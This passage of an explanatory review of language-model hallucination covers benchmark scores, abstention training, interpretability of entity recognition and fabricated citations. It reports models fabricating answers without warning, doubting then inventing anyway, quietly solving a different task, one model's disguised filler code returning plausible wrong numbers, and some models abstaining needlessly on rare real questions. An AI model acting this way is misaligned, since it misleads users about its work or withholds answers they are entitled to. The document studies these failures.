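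| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% | about −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of these four models because it abstains so often. But when it gives a definite answer, it is wrong slightly more often than GPT-5. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean users can trust the answers a model gives.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A model that abstained from every question would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The team also used leading models' answers to select hard questions, so these error rates would overstate how often models err on everyday ones. Stronger models did not reliably show more restraint. Llama 3.1 405B scored better than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, although both are more capable overall.

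The website Live in the Future, a secondary source, lists hallucination rates on the same benchmark for models from 2026: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 has a higher rate than GPT-5 because it abstains less often on questions it can't answer correctly. But if the site's accuracy figure of 57% is right, GPT-5.5 also answers more questions correctly, and it gives wrong answers to about 37% of all questions, compared with about 49% for GPT-5.

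### Telling a model the penalty

The AA-Omniscience prompt tells models to be confident but doesn't specify how confident. One model might answer when it is at least 50% confident and another only at 90%, and the scoring would favour the first. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the reward for abstaining or the penalty for an error in the question itself. The same model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

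They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers each question twice, gives its first answer if it judges that the two agree, and otherwise abstains. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, it improved every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, abstaining made no sense, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers.

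Without the double check, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, even though the penalty stated in the prompt made answering worthwhile only when a model was more than 75% sure.

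This experiment supports the narrower part of the argument, that ordinary grading discourages a method that reduces errors. It doesn't test whether such grading caused the models to guess, which would require comparing similar models trained under different scoring rules. *From Loops to Oops* found more inventions after instruction tuning, which is consistent with the theory, but instruction tuning also changes much else about a model. The negative scores could also come from overconfidence, since a model that abstains below 75% confidence will still answer if it wrongly estimates that its answer is 90% likely to be correct.

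OpenAI argues in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that accuracy will never reach 100%, even as models learn more and search better, because some questions have no available answer. For example, no model can correctly list 20 genes when only 12 exist. Even when a model can search, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess if the search finds nothing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that adding more tests for hallucination won't be enough while most of the main benchmarks reward guessing, and recommends changing how those benchmarks score errors. Developers would still have to agree on how heavily to penalise an error. An invented gene might waste an afternoon in a laboratory but do serious harm in a clinical report, and a single penalty cannot reflect both. Open rubrics partly avoid this problem because they state the penalty, which can vary for the same question.

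### Signals for familiar names

Incentives could explain why training leaves models prone to guessing, but not what happens inside a model when it answers one question and declines another. Research on models' internal workings suggests that whether a model answers depends partly on whether it recognises the name in the question.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in two Gemma 2 models (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the names in between.

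They then examined the models' internal activity with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. Some features were active almost exclusively on one group, and the best ones separated the two groups for all four types of name. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that separated the groups most clearly were in the middle layers.

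The team changed the features to test whether they affect the reply or only accompany recognition. When they added the "unknown" feature to the internal activity of the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this feature, it declined much less often. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The unmodified model had declined to answer that question. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

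These interventions are good evidence that the features influence refusals. However, the added signal was about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point, so the experiment doesn't show how much the feature usually contributes. The team also found that the "unknown" feature weakened the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name and carry them to the end of the question, where the answer begins. This may be how it causes refusals.

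The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained model, yet their features affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this to mean that chat training used an existing recognition signal. This fits the argument about incentives, since pretraining could supply the signal while later training determines how strongly it leads the model to say "I don't know".

Researchers at Anthropic found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises their work as showing that the model tends to decline by default, but that features for known names suppress this tendency. If a name is familiar enough to suppress it but the model has not learned the requested fact, nothing else in this circuit stops the model from inventing an answer.

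A model can also recognise a name but have the wrong facts about it. The same follow-up extended the Gemma experiments beyond English and found that, in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the recognition features still affected its behaviour even though its knowledge was wrong.

This account also applies to lists, but the experiments don't test that directly. A model that knows seven of a disorder's 12 genes will probably recognise the disorder's name, and that could suppress a refusal for the whole request. But recognising the name doesn't indicate whether the model knows an eighth gene, which is what the decision to stop after the seventh depends on. Ferrando and colleagues excluded names that a model knew only a little about, and they asked for one fact at a time. Their results therefore better explain how a model might decline a question about an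 unfamiliar disorder than how it might stop partway through a list about a familiar one.

### Errors despite knowing the facts

Both the singleton bound and the recognition circuit concern missing knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models also make errors when they know the relevant facts. They wrote descriptions that could apply to either of two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose the right scientist without a search tool. The researchers also asked about the facts separately to check whether the model knew them.

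Eight combinations of model and reasoning setting from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families had error rates between 2.5% and 37.2% on 2,925 questions when the choices were names alone. In many of these errors, the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Gemini made 18 mistakes and DeepSeek made 182 in a second test of 500 everyday choices where the obvious option broke a practical constraint.

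Hu and colleagues explain these errors by how often associations appear in the training text. A very common association can outweigh the detail in the question that should decide the answer. Their mathematical model partly assumes this result, because in it the rest of the question doesn't affect which of the two candidates seems more likely. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, but they don't show directly that frequency in the training text caused the errors.

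The results limit what the singleton bound can explain. They are less of a challenge to the broader comparison between judging and generating, which allows for errors from a model that handles a task badly. They also provide little evidence about abstention, since both tests required the model to choose one of the options. A model asked for a list of genes may add one from a better-known disorder with similar symptoms, even if it can match each gene to the right disorder when asked about them one by one. Training it to abstain when it lacks information may not prevent that error, because the model has the information but fails to use it.

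## Placeholders and plausible inventions

A chat model that keeps filling a list after its knowledge runs out can write anything from "Gene 8" to a real gene that causes a different disease. A reader will spot some of these entries at a glance and others only after checking a database. References show the whole range, because each one has several fields (authors, title, journal, year, identifier) and any of them can be false.

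GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text and false citations, collected many examples from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and listed 100 of them in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues). The table orders the main types by how hard they are to notice. Its last example comes from *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), a study of generated code.

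| Type of invented item | Example | How a reader can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered dummy or template name | "Gene 8", "Firstname Lastname" | Read the entry |
| Dummy identifier | A preprint number ending in "XXXX" | Read the identifier |
| Well-formed but false identifier | A DOI that does not exist | Look up the identifier |
| Recombined real parts | A real title with the authors of another paper | Compare every field with the true record |
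| Real item that does not meet the request | An unrelated Python package for a task involving oscilloscope files | Find out what the item is |

### How each type could arise

Most explanations for these entries are inferences from how models generate text, not experimental results. Writing guides and sample bibliographies use phrases like "Firstname Lastname" to mark where a name goes, and models have presumably learned to do the same. A model that has not learned who wrote a paper might split 95% of the probability equally among 2,000 real surnames and give the other 5% to a template name. Each surname would then have less than 0.05%, making the template name by far the most likely single continuation. For numbered dummies, the pattern alone makes "Gene 9" likely after "Gene 8".

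Dummy identifiers seem to appear where the digits stop following a pattern. One NeurIPS paper cites a 2023 preprint numbered "2305.XXXX". Numbers on the preprint server arXiv begin with four digits for the year and month, which a model can partly work out from the date. The remaining digits are arbitrary, so a model can't get them right unless it has memorised them. Another citation in the GPTZero list has the page numbers 1234–1243 and a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) ending in 001234. These digits have the right form, but an attentive reader might find them suspicious.

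*CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, counts an identifier as fabricated if it is invalid or belongs to a different work. Readers can catch a DOI that leads nowhere by clicking it, but if they only check that the link works, they will miss an identifier that leads to the wrong paper. A model can produce such an identifier without having retrieved the other paper, because preprint numbers run consecutively and a made-up number in the usual range will often belong to a real preprint.

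In recombined references, each part is real or likely on its own, but the combination is false. One NeurIPS paper cites a real article on a system called DeepFM, but gives the authors, year and conference from a different paper, by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a similar reference in computing education research, with a real title and venue but a list of prominent scholars who had not written the paper. Models are likely to fill in a reference with the names of well-known researchers in its field, whereas the correct author list for one paper is much rarer in their training data.

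Checking that an item exists won't catch a real item that doesn't meet the request. For example, the model MiniMax-M2.7 recommended installing "pywfm" to read oscilloscope waveform files. A Python package with that name exists, but it is unrelated software from 2015 for factorisation machines, a machine-learning method.

Barali and Paudel found padding and Usman found invented answers, so required fields could contribute to all of these types. Neither experiment measured template names or false DOIs, which makes applying their results to the fields of a reference an inference, though a reasonable one.

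Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, quotes a related explanation from the NeurIPS board for the false citations. The board suggested that authors may have given a model a partial description of a source and asked for a reference in BibTeX, a format with a labelled field for each detail. The model would then have been completing the record of a real paper rather than recommending one.

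### One hundred citations from NeurIPS papers

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies all 100 citations in the GPTZero list. They came from 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted, and three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari gave every citation a primary code for its most prominent fault and a secondary code for another fault.

| Type | Primary code | Secondary code |
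|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication: no overlap with any real work | 66 | 1 |
| Partial corruption: a mixture of real and false details | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking: a valid identifier for another paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination: a fitting title that does not exist | 1 | 63 |

Ansari's coding procedure assigned two codes to every citation. This guaranteed that all 100 citations would show at least two faults, which Ansari presents as a critical finding. The secondary codes still show which faults occur together. Of the 66 total fabrications, 50 also had a title that suited the field, so a reviewer who checks only whether a title sounds right would miss them.

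The two citations whose main fault is a placeholder are in the same paper. One attributes "Drivlme: A large-scale multi-agent driving benchmark" to "Firstname Lastname and Others" and says the URL or preprint number is "to be updated". The other attributes a 2024 paper called "Robotslang" to the same placeholder name and describes it as "To appear". Shmatko and colleagues think both may refer to real articles, which came out in 2024 and 2020. If so, the dates were also wrong, a less obvious fault that would have remained if an author had fixed only the names.

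The four secondary placeholders are probably three preprint numbers ending in "XXXX" and a citation to "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang". If so, all six placeholders come from three papers, and the figure of 2%, or 6% with the secondary codes, depends heavily on how three groups of authors prepared their references.

GPTZero's method limits the sample further. The company scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with its own product, and its staff checked the citations that the software flagged. Its definition of a hallucinated citation excludes missing identifiers and other faults that a person could plausibly have made, so the sample can't show how often models leave a field blank. The sample also leaves out references that authors corrected before submission. Authors are more likely to have spotted "Firstname Lastname" than a false page number, so placeholders may well be more common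 in raw model output than in published papers.

The models and prompts behind these citations are also unknown. A person could have typed "to be updated" as a reminder and forgotten about it. Ansari treats the template names as clear evidence that a language model was used, which is plausible but not certain.

Ansari coded the citations alone, and acknowledges that the line between total fabrication and partial corruption can be unclear. For example, Ansari describes the list's citation to "Mineclip" as a total fabrication with a preprint number belonging to another paper. The researchers who cited it later explained that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference, and supplied the real one, "Mine your own view". Both citations name Mehdi Azabou as first author. This apparent invention therefore stood in for a real paper. Ansari argues from the 66% figure that models usually invent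 references instead of corrupting real ones, but the finished citations can't establish that.

Ansari also proposes that models may copy false references from their training text. The evidence is that a citation in a NeurIPS paper had appeared in an earlier preprint, where later versions corrected it. However, both papers are about a system called NFL-BA and have very similar titles. The preprint seems to be an earlier version of the NeurIPS paper, so the authors may have carried over their own reference. Models could still learn false references from training text, but this case doesn't show that they do.

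### References under five kinds of prompt

A controlled test avoids some of these problems, because the researchers know which model produced each reference and can count them all. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models 144 questions from six fields, including medicine and computer science. The models had no search tool and had to write a paragraph and a list of references in a fixed format, with the title, authors, venue, year, DOI and, if available, URL of each.

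Each question appeared in five versions. The baseline asked for exactly five references. A second version added a range of publication years, always ending in 2025, and a third asked for a survey of the field with eight references. A fourth, the "non-disclosure" version, told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents. The last combined all three constraints and asked for eight references. The prompts produced 2,880 replies with 17,443 references.

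A program searched two scholarly databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored how well each reference matched the records it found:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t, a, y and v measure agreement in title, authors, year and venue, each from 0 to 1. A reference scoring at least 0.85 counted as existing, one scoring below 0.60 counted as fabricated, and anything between was unresolved. A reference with a real title and the right year and venue but entirely wrong authors scores 0.80, so it would be unresolved. The score has no term for the DOI, so a reference can count as existing even if its DOI is false.

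Each table cell shows the percentage of references that existed, then the percentage that the program classed as fabricated. The rest were unresolved.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1 / 15.7 | 23.5 / 28.1 | 6.8 / 36.9 | 9.0 / 44.2 |
| Range of years | 11.9 / 34.7 | 1.9 / 45.1 | 1.1 / 39.4 | 1.4 / 45.5 |
| Survey | 47.5 / 16.1 | 20.3 / 30.2 | 3.8 / 43.6 | 2.0 / 54.7 |
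| Non-disclosure | 34.9 / 16.5 | 17.5 / 31.7 | 4.5 / 39.8 | 7.8 / 41.0 |
| All three | 10.6 / 35.9 | 0.5 / 45.2 | 0.8 / 38.6 | 0.1 / 50.7 |

The true fabrication rates are probably higher. Of the 35 unresolved references the researchers checked by hand, 16 were fabricated and only four clearly existed.

The range of years harmed accuracy more than any other single constraint. The models nearly always gave a year within the range (at most 2.6% of references fell outside it), but usually no real paper matched the reference. With all three constraints, they also gave close to the requested eight references, averaging 7.4 to 8.0, even though almost none of GPT-4o's existed. Checking only the dates and the length of the list would therefore have revealed few problems.

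The non-disclosure instruction had a smaller effect on whether references existed, and the drop was barely statistically significant for GPT-4o and Llama. Its effect on identifiers was more unusual. Zhao, Tang and Qian inspected the output and found that models often left out the DOI or wrote "n/a" instead. The paper gives no overall count of "n/a" entries and reports only that the share of Llama's references with a DOI fell by 11.4 percentage points.

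An "n/a" here is a fallback string for a single field and doesn't necessarily indicate missing knowledge. The questions were the same as in the baseline, so the instruction must have caused the change. A model might have avoided giving a DOI because that could look like claiming to remember the document. This is speculative, since the researchers tried only one wording of the instruction and always asked for the same fields.

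GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, so their rates are mainly of historical interest. *ResearchMath-14K* found that newer models still invent mathematics references when they have no search tool. The same happens with medical references.

### Disclosure in generated code

None of these reference studies measured how often a model warns the user that an entry is made up. Two September 2026 studies of code come closer to measuring this, because a model can put such a warning in a comment or in the text around a program.

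Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, asked three inexpensive models to write Java methods for 992 mathematical problems, with instructions to keep their first attempt and not to insert known answers. Of the 7,593 methods the models produced, 2,913 contained no attempt to compute the answer, and some of these returned a fixed number.

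The study defines an acknowledged placeholder as a made-up value with a comment admitting that it is a placeholder or that the real calculation is missing. The text gives these as 16.1% of non-attempts, but the table counts 317 out of 2,913, which is 10.9%. By either figure, most non-attempts carried no such admission. The overall rate mostly reflects the behaviour of one model. Gemini Flash 3 acknowledged 303 of its 1,020 non-attempts, compared with 12 of 1,278 for GPT-5.4 mini and 2 of 615 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

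GPT-5.4 mini also produced a much less visible kind of filler, which a search for repeated or fixed values would not have found. In 792 methods, it used a routine that multiplied the problem's number by 97, added 13 and scrambled the result. The routine never used the problem itself but returned a different plausible number each time, and all 792 answers were wrong.

Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models on 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil. Some called for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others named software packages that do not exist. The researchers also included 91 similar tasks that were possible, to catch models that refused too readily. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the replies.

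On the impossible requests, 54% of replies contained fabricated code or claims, and 31% were refusals. The rest gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. Among the fabricated replies:

- 66% gave no warning
- 19% said that something might not exist or might be impossible, then fabricated it anyway
- 13% quietly solved a different task
- about 1.5% were skeletons, placeholders, repeated text or empty replies, and most of these came from models that used up their output limit while reasoning

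These proportions are approximate, because the judge agreed with human labels on the type of behaviour in only 67% of the cases checked. The three models that fabricated least included warnings in 29% of their fabricated replies, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice an impossible request before they learn to refuse it. The pattern fits this suggestion, but comparing different models can't show how any one of them learned.

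Models fabricated especially often when a request named a plausible but nonexistent package. Sixteen of the 17 models invented details for one such package, "dotenv-vault-lite". MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest overall fabrication rate, attributed another to Microsoft, giving the user a false reason to trust the package. Invented package names carry an added danger because an attacker can register one and wait for someone to install it.

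### How far the results apply to lists

The code studies show that a model can express doubt and still invent an answer, as Qwen3.5-9B did when it padded lists for Barali and Paudel. That part of the result probably also applies to requests for specialised lists.

In the Java study, models also seemed to recall some answers from memory. When a model returned a fixed number, it matched the published answer in 44.3% of cases for the first 100 problems, which are widely discussed online, but in only 0.1% of cases from problem 401 onwards. The code looked the same whether the model had remembered the number or made it up, just as real and invented entries look the same in a padded list.

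The percentages from the Java prompt aren't a reliable guide to lists of genes or references. Programmers often leave labelled placeholders in unfinished code, so models have probably seen far more of them there than in biomedical lists, which could make warnings more common in code. But the Java prompt gave models no approved way to report that they couldn't solve a problem, whereas a chat reply can easily include a note. That could make warnings more common in lists. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

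The requests also differed, in that Dasu and colleagues put the false package name in the question, while a model padding a list must generate the false name itself. Neither study tested the most capable closed models, so the results may not describe those models even on code.

### Is a visible placeholder the more honest failure?

Adikari and Herath call the acknowledged placeholder "the honest case". A good reason to prefer it to a plausible invention is that the user can delete "Gene 8" to "Gene 20" and keep the seven correct genes. If those 13 entries were false gene symbols, the user would have to look up all 20 to find the correct ones. Simple pattern matching can also find many placeholders, but not a false gene symbol that has the right form.

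This advantage depends on someone reading the output. Neither the authors nor the reviewers caught "Firstname Lastname" before it reached the published record of a major conference. Plausible inventions reach print too. *Testing Our Foundations* found 30 hallucinated references in 14 computing-education papers, and *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports 300 papers with such references at computational linguistics conferences. These counts can't show which type is more likely to escape notice, because nobody knows how many of each the authors removed before publication.

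A program designed to read gene symbols may store "Gene 8" as a gene, and it will count 20 entries in the list. In the Java study, someone reading the code could see a comment marking a value as made up, but a program calling the method received only the value. Another 100 methods returned a sentence instead of a number. A person would notice that at once, but software that used the sentence in a calculation would fail.

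Such a failure can be preferable to silently using a wrong number, since it alerts someone to the problem. A better design would let the program accept an empty field or a shorter list. Barali and Paudel's results suggest that this helps but isn't enough, since even when "N/A" was allowed, about half of the lists under an enforced minimum were still too long.

Calling placeholders "honest" is also misleading if it implies that they reliably show what the model knows. The "n/a" entries under the non-disclosure prompt followed a change of instruction, and the "Firstname Lastname" citations had wrong dates as well as missing names. A placeholder is a good reason to check an entry, but the lack of one is not evidence that an entry is correct.

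## Refusals and fallback strings

When a user of a hospital's chat app asks for the genes linked to a rare disorder, the reply may not name any. The cause could be learned abstention, a fallback string chosen by the app's developer, a search that found nothing or a policy refusal. The example wordings in the table are made up.

| Source | What happened | Possible reply | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
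| Learned abstention | Training made the model likely to decline when it lacks the knowledge | "I'm not certain which genes are linked to this disorder" | A search tool, or a model that knows more |
| Developer's fallback string | The app's prompt told the model what to write if it doesn't know | "No information available" | A prompt that accepts a partial list |
| Empty search | The app searched a database and found nothing | "No results found" | Another spelling of the disorder, or another database |
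| Policy refusal | The model or a separate filter treated the request as disallowed | "I can't help with medical diagnosis" | Rewording, if the model misread the request |

These sources can overlap. A fallback instruction supplies the words, but the model's ability to recognise when it can't answer depends on its training. When a search finds nothing, some apps return a fixed message without running the model. Others instruct the model to answer only from the documents found, so a model that could list seven of the genes from its training must leave them out.

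Many programs tell the model to return a single string, such as "N/A", whenever it has no answer. A misspelled disorder name, a gap in the model's knowledge and a mistaken policy refusal then all produce the same output, although each needs a different fix. Software can record some causes itself, such as a search that returned no documents or a separate filter that blocked the request, but it can't record why the model declined. Asking the model afterwards isn't reliable, because it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text.

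### What developers tell models to do

*From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) analysed 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications, including tools from Uber and Microsoft. A template is a fixed prompt with gaps for the user's input. About 36% of the templates contained constraints on the reply, and nearly half of those constraints were about what the model should avoid.

Some fallback instructions deal with missing knowledge. A typical one for a model that lacks the answer is "just say that you don't know, don't try to make up an answer". Another is "you may make inferences, but make it clear in your answer". For a gene list, the first could lead a model to withhold everything, while the second would let it add guesses if it labelled them. Neither covers the common case in which the model knows only some of the genes.

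Format instructions can make this worse. JSON was the most common output format after ordinary text, and models often surround it with explanations that a program can't read. When Mao and colleagues tested a line forbidding any text outside the JSON, the share of replies containing only JSON rose from 40% to 100% for Llama 3 70B and from 87% to 100% for GPT-4o. This helps software, but unless the format includes a field for notes, the model has nowhere to write that its list is incomplete. It can only return the list without a caveat or return a fallback string.

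### Questions about things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests whether models decline to answer when asked about things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen generated 62,411 fake names, of which 36,901 were terms, most of them medical, and 25,510 were names of events, works and places. A program made the terms by replacing words in real ones, sometimes with a blend of two words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". It made event names such as "Delta Air train crash" by recombining parts of real ones. The researchers then discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

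That filter can't guarantee that a phrase is meaningless. A reader could reasonably take "levamisole dermatitis", one of the generated terms, to mean skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. A model that gives this definition without a caveat is guessing, but its guess is more sensible than a made-up history of the disease.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies. It counted a reply as an abstention if the reply expressed uncertainty, pointed out a problem with the question, asked for more context or answered a corrected question. It counted every other reply as an invention. On a sample of 120 replies, the judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

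Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole set. The table shows how often they invented an answer, averaged over 17 categories of names.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
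| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
| All six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

Models invented answers about twice as often when asked what a term meant as when asked whether it existed. A question about meaning assumes that the term is real, just as a request for the genes behind a disorder assumes that the disorder exists and has known genes, so the rate for meaning questions is the better guide to list requests. For made-up disease names such as "hemophilia lymphoma", the averages were higher, at about 22% for existence and 47% for meaning. Models invented meanings for coined medical words such as "Clutterine" only 22% of the time. Familiar words in a false name may make the name seem familiar, which would fit the recognition signals that Ferrando and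 colleagues found, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

Jung and Gonen tested 15 other models or model versions on smaller samples, and neither size nor specialisation reliably helped. Llama 3 70B invented meanings for 51% of terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter version. MedGemma, a medical model, invented answers about medical terms in 47% of cases, compared with 90% for the general model of the same size. But BioMistral invented answers in 76% of cases, compared with 67% for its general counterpart.

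Some models recognised false terms well only when asked directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 3% of the false terms as real but invented meanings for 35% of the false terms. With little reasoning, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B accepted 4% as real and invented meanings for 55%. With a medium reasoning setting, its rate of invented meanings fell to 41%, but this excludes about a fifth of its replies, which it ran out of space to finish.

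One of the prompts asks for a list of the three entities most similar to the made-up term. The results group it with other questions about related concepts, such as which one people most often confuse with the term. Models invented answers to this group more often than to questions about dates and places, possibly because many more answers seem plausible. A list of similar entities is also hard to check, because all three could be real and looking them up would not reveal that the original term is made up.

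A model could score perfectly on this benchmark by declining every question, so Jung and Gonen also asked about real terms. Most models abstained more often on false terms than on common real ones. However, the three that invented answers least often, Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models, also tended to abstain more on real terms. Some of those abstentions were reasonable, since a question about when a scientific term "emerged" may have no clear answer. In many of them, the model accepted that the term was real but declined to give a date or place.

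Abstention rates on false terms correlated strongly with those on rare real terms (0.76) but weakly with those on common ones (0.32). A model that usually declines questions about imaginary disorders may therefore often decline questions about rare real ones too. The comparison doesn't measure how much the model knows about the rare disorders, so it can't show whether those refusals are needless.

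Jung and Gonen noticed that chat products with a search tool often abstained on false terms, probably because the search found nothing. They did not measure this, and they point out that a search for a rare real term may return a few matches but too little information for the model to answer reliably. Searches in languages other than English may also find too little about real things, which would lead to needless abstention.

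### Unanswerable questions and reasoning

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, covered a wider range of questions that a model should not answer directly. They combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorted them into six scenarios:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question contains a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
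- the answer depends on personal views
- the question lacks necessary context, such as a dog's weight when asking about its dose
- the user's intention is unclear

A request for 20 genes when only 12 exist contains a false premise. But none of these scenarios directly covers the other problem in the gene example, where the answer is well documented and the model hasn't learned it. The results are therefore better evidence of whether models can detect a faulty question than gaps in their own knowledge.

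The main measure was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Partial answers could count as abstentions, but the researchers excluded refusals on safety grounds. Llama 3.1 8B judged the replies and matched human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt included a label for whether the tested model should have abstained. This could have biased its decisions, although the prompt also included a warning that the label might be wrong.

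Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall of the 20 models, at 71%, and GPT-4o had 69%. Larger Llama models were no better than smaller ones. Models almost never abstained on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models from which developers had made them:

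| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same, trained to reason (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same, trained to reason (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points. Reasoning text often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer, as with the padded lists that Barali and Paudel studied. More reasoning raised s1.1's accuracy, but its recall either fell or did not improve. More reasoning had no consistent effect on OpenAI's o1.

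These models are from 2024 and early 2025. Jung and Gonen tested a later reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, which also invented more answers than most of the other models they tested, but they didn't compare it with a version without reasoning training. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rates suggest that some developers' 2026 models abstain much more readily than others'.

Both ordinary and reasoning models also abstained more often on unanswerable questions when the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to a model, described the situations that call for abstention. Needless abstention increased little. A simpler instruction had backfired in *From Loops to Oops*, but the newer prompt described particular kinds of faulty question and didn't also ask for 25 items.

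### Training on examples of "I don't know"

Instruction tuning can teach a model to guess if every training question comes with an answer. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed an early remedy:

1. The model answers a set of training questions with known answers.
2. A program compares each reply with the correct answer and sorts the questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong.
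3. The program adds "I am sure" to the training answers for the first group and "I am unsure" to those for the second.
4. The model trains on these examples as it would in ordinary instruction tuning.

Another version replaces the answer with a statement of uncertainty. The labels depend on what one model got right, so a different model needs new ones, as does a model that gains access to documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a version for models with search, which chooses between an answer and a refusal based on what the model can answer with the documents it has.

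Zhang and colleagues found that their models were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer. This measure does not account for needless refusals, so a model can improve its score by declining all but the easiest questions. A second measure, which is higher when a model is most confident in its correct answers, usually improved as well, though one model with 7 billion parameters did slightly worse on unfamiliar topics than it did after ordinary tuning.

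Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, avoided labelled questions by adding a new token to the model's vocabulary to stand for "I don't know". They then continued pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's most likely next token was wrong, they moved part of the training target, λ, from the correct token to the new one:

λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / probability of the most likely token)

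If the model gives the correct token a probability of 10% and a wrong one 40%, λ is 37.5%, so the training target is 62.5% for the correct token and 37.5% for "I don't know". The factor of one half means the correct token always gets the larger share of the target. When the model is right, an extra penalty discourages it from giving any probability to "I don't know".

This made Mistral 7B much more precise, but on rare facts the model also gave fewer correct answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, precision rose from 52% to 73% and the share of questions answered correctly stayed at 52%. On PopQA, which contains many rare facts, precision rose from 36% to 78%, but the share answered correctly fell from 36% to 21%. Out of 100 PopQA questions, the original model would get about 36 right and 64 wrong, while the retrained one would get about 21 right and 6 wrong and decline the rest.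 Many users would accept losing about 15 correct answers to avoid almost 60 errors, but the lost answers involve the kind of rare knowledge that specialised lists require.

Discarding the original model's least confident answers also left 21% of PopQA questions answered correctly, with a precision of 65%. The training therefore improved on this basic filter, but by less than the comparison with the unfiltered model suggests.

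### Rewards that separate abstaining from error

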